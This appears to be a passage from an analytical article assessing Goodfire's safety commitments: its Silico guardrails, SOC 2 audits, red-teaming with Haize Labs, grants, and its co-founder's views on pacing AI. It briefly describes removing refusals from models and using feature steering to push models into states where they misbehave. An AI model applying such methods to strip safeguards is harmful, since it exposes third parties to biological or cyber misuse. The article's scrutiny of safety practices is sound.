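Balsam also based his limits on the size of the model a customer wants to change. He thought removing the refusals from an 8-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen would harm nobody, but he wouldn't want to let anyone strip the safeguards from an agent with trillions of parameters. This rule is sensible, although size is only a rough guide to what a model can do, and small models tend to become more capable each year.

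Goodfire's written rules are looser. As of June 2026, its Silico terms forbid customers to break the law or infringe other people's rights, but don't specifically ban biological or cyber misuse. Removing a model's refusals is generally legal, so Balsam's limit depends on guardrails that Goodfire can change without telling anyone. If Goodfire notices that a customer's use of Silico poses a security risk to a third party, it can suspend that customer. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also apply to their own models.

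Balsam said the hard part was knowing when to apply the guardrails. A researcher who wants to learn where a model stores knowledge about toxins may run the same experiments as someone who wants to extract it. In 2024, Goodfire dealt with this by inviting safety researchers to request access to the filtered features by email. It hasn't said how many people asked or how many it turned down.

### A security audit isn't a safety audit

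Goodfire promised "regular safety audits and updates". It hasn't published a safety audit, though it may have carried some out privately. According to its *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance*, an independent auditor conducted a different kind of audit and found no exceptions, meaning that none of the controls it tested had failed.

SOC 2 is a standard from the American accountants' professional body for checking how a company protects the information it handles. In a Type II audit, the auditor checks whether the company's controls were well designed and whether they worked over a period of months. Goodfire also obtained a SOC 3 report, a summary that anyone can download.

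A SOC 2 audit of the retailer would check that only authorised staff could open the database of customers' addresses. It wouldn't involve asking the chatbot for an address, so the retailer could pass with no exceptions even if the chatbot gave addresses to anyone who claimed to be a courier.

The audit is still useful for safety. A developer that connects an unreleased model to Silico needs to know that nobody can steal it, and would probably insist on an audit like this one. But the SOC 2 report can't show whether Silico's guardrails stop a customer from making a dangerous model more dangerous, or whether Goodfire's probes catch what the company claims they catch.

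To audit Silico's safety, Goodfire could hire outside testers to attempt a list of things the platform shouldn't allow, such as removing the safeguards from a very large model. If the guardrails stopped 190 of 200 attempts, Goodfire would know that 5% got through. It could repeat the test after each major update and publish the results without explaining how the guardrails work.

That would also answer Balsam, who told The Cognitive Revolution that he didn't want to describe all the guardrails because that would make them easier to get around. This is a fair reason to keep the details secret, but it doesn't explain why Goodfire has published so little about the results. By April 2026, Goodfire's blog had thirteen posts, and judging by their titles, only the one from December 2024 was mainly about the company's own safety measures.

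Goodfire has been more open about its research. Balsam said the company had published nearly all of it. He also denied that Goodfire was "secretly doing RSI", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. But Goodfire committed to being open about its safety measures, and a list of papers doesn't show how it decides what customers may do.

### Work with safety researchers

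The best evidence that Goodfire has kept its safety commitments is its work with other safety researchers. Its 2024 post cited a joint project with Haize Labs that used feature steering to find weaknesses in models. By increasing a feature's activation, a red-teamer can find out whether a model would misbehave in a state that ordinary prompts rarely reach.

That project used Goodfire's tool to test models, rather than testing the tool's own safeguards. The post promised collaboration on both. Goodfire hasn't published an outside test of Ember's filters or Silico's guardrails.

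In October 2025, Goodfire announced a fellowship for interpretability researchers. According to an archived copy of the announcement on Longterm Wiki, each fellow works with a senior Goodfire researcher for three months and has to produce something tangible, such as a paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure. The suggested topics included how models memorise their training data and how interpretability could help scientific discovery. The programme trains people in a very small field and probably also helps Goodfire recruit. It isn't purely a contribution to safety, because a fellow could spend all three months on biology or on a product.

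Balsam has kept up his ties to the safety community. He graduated from the AI alignment course run by BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, and agreed to speak at its online event *Inside Goodfire*. The event's description also advertised jobs at Goodfire.

Goodfire's offer to safety researchers who want to use Silico is harder to assess. Everyone could have it at half price for the first two months. That would save someone who subscribed at launch about $1,000, leaving $11,000 to pay over the first year, still too much for most students and independent researchers. Balsam said Goodfire would give grants of extended access to researchers in AI safety and the life sciences and expected to be "pretty generous", but was still working out many of the details.

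Goodfire hasn't said how many grants it has made, or how it divides them between the two fields. Giving twenty safety researchers a free seat for a year would cost it $240,000 at list price, about 0.16% of what it raised in February 2026, so it could easily afford to. The real cost wouldn't be much lower, since Balsam said Goodfire wasn't making significant money on individual subscriptions. A published list of recipients and their findings would let outsiders check whether Goodfire has kept this promise, but by late 2026 there was no sign of one.

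### Balsam and the letter on slowing AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Amodei was among the 1,134 people who had signed at launch, and by the next day there were more than 1,200 signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement asks for the means to slow AI down if that becomes necessary, but doesn't commit signatories to slowing down now.

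Balsam, a co-founder, signed it too. He told The Cognitive Revolution that he was "pretty worried" about AI helping to cause a biological disaster, and that it might happen in ways as strange as the recent cyber incidents. Ideally, he said, developers would build perhaps one more generation of models and then pause for a while. Staff and critics can hold him to these public statements, but he was speaking for himself, and his signature doesn't bind Goodfire.

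It is also hard to reconcile with what Goodfire sells, because Silico automates a small part of AI development. One customer, Prime Intellect, uses it to automate post-training. Balsam answers that reducing the risks of AI also depends on research, so the world should give more people the tools to do that research while building ways to slow the most dangerous work. The argument is sound if Silico helps safety research more than it helps the work that makes models more powerful. If it speeds up both equally, it would make it harder for a government to slow AI development.

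Goodfire could probably find out which is happening by using the workflow data it collects from Silico to sort the projects by purpose. It could then publish the share that concern safety.
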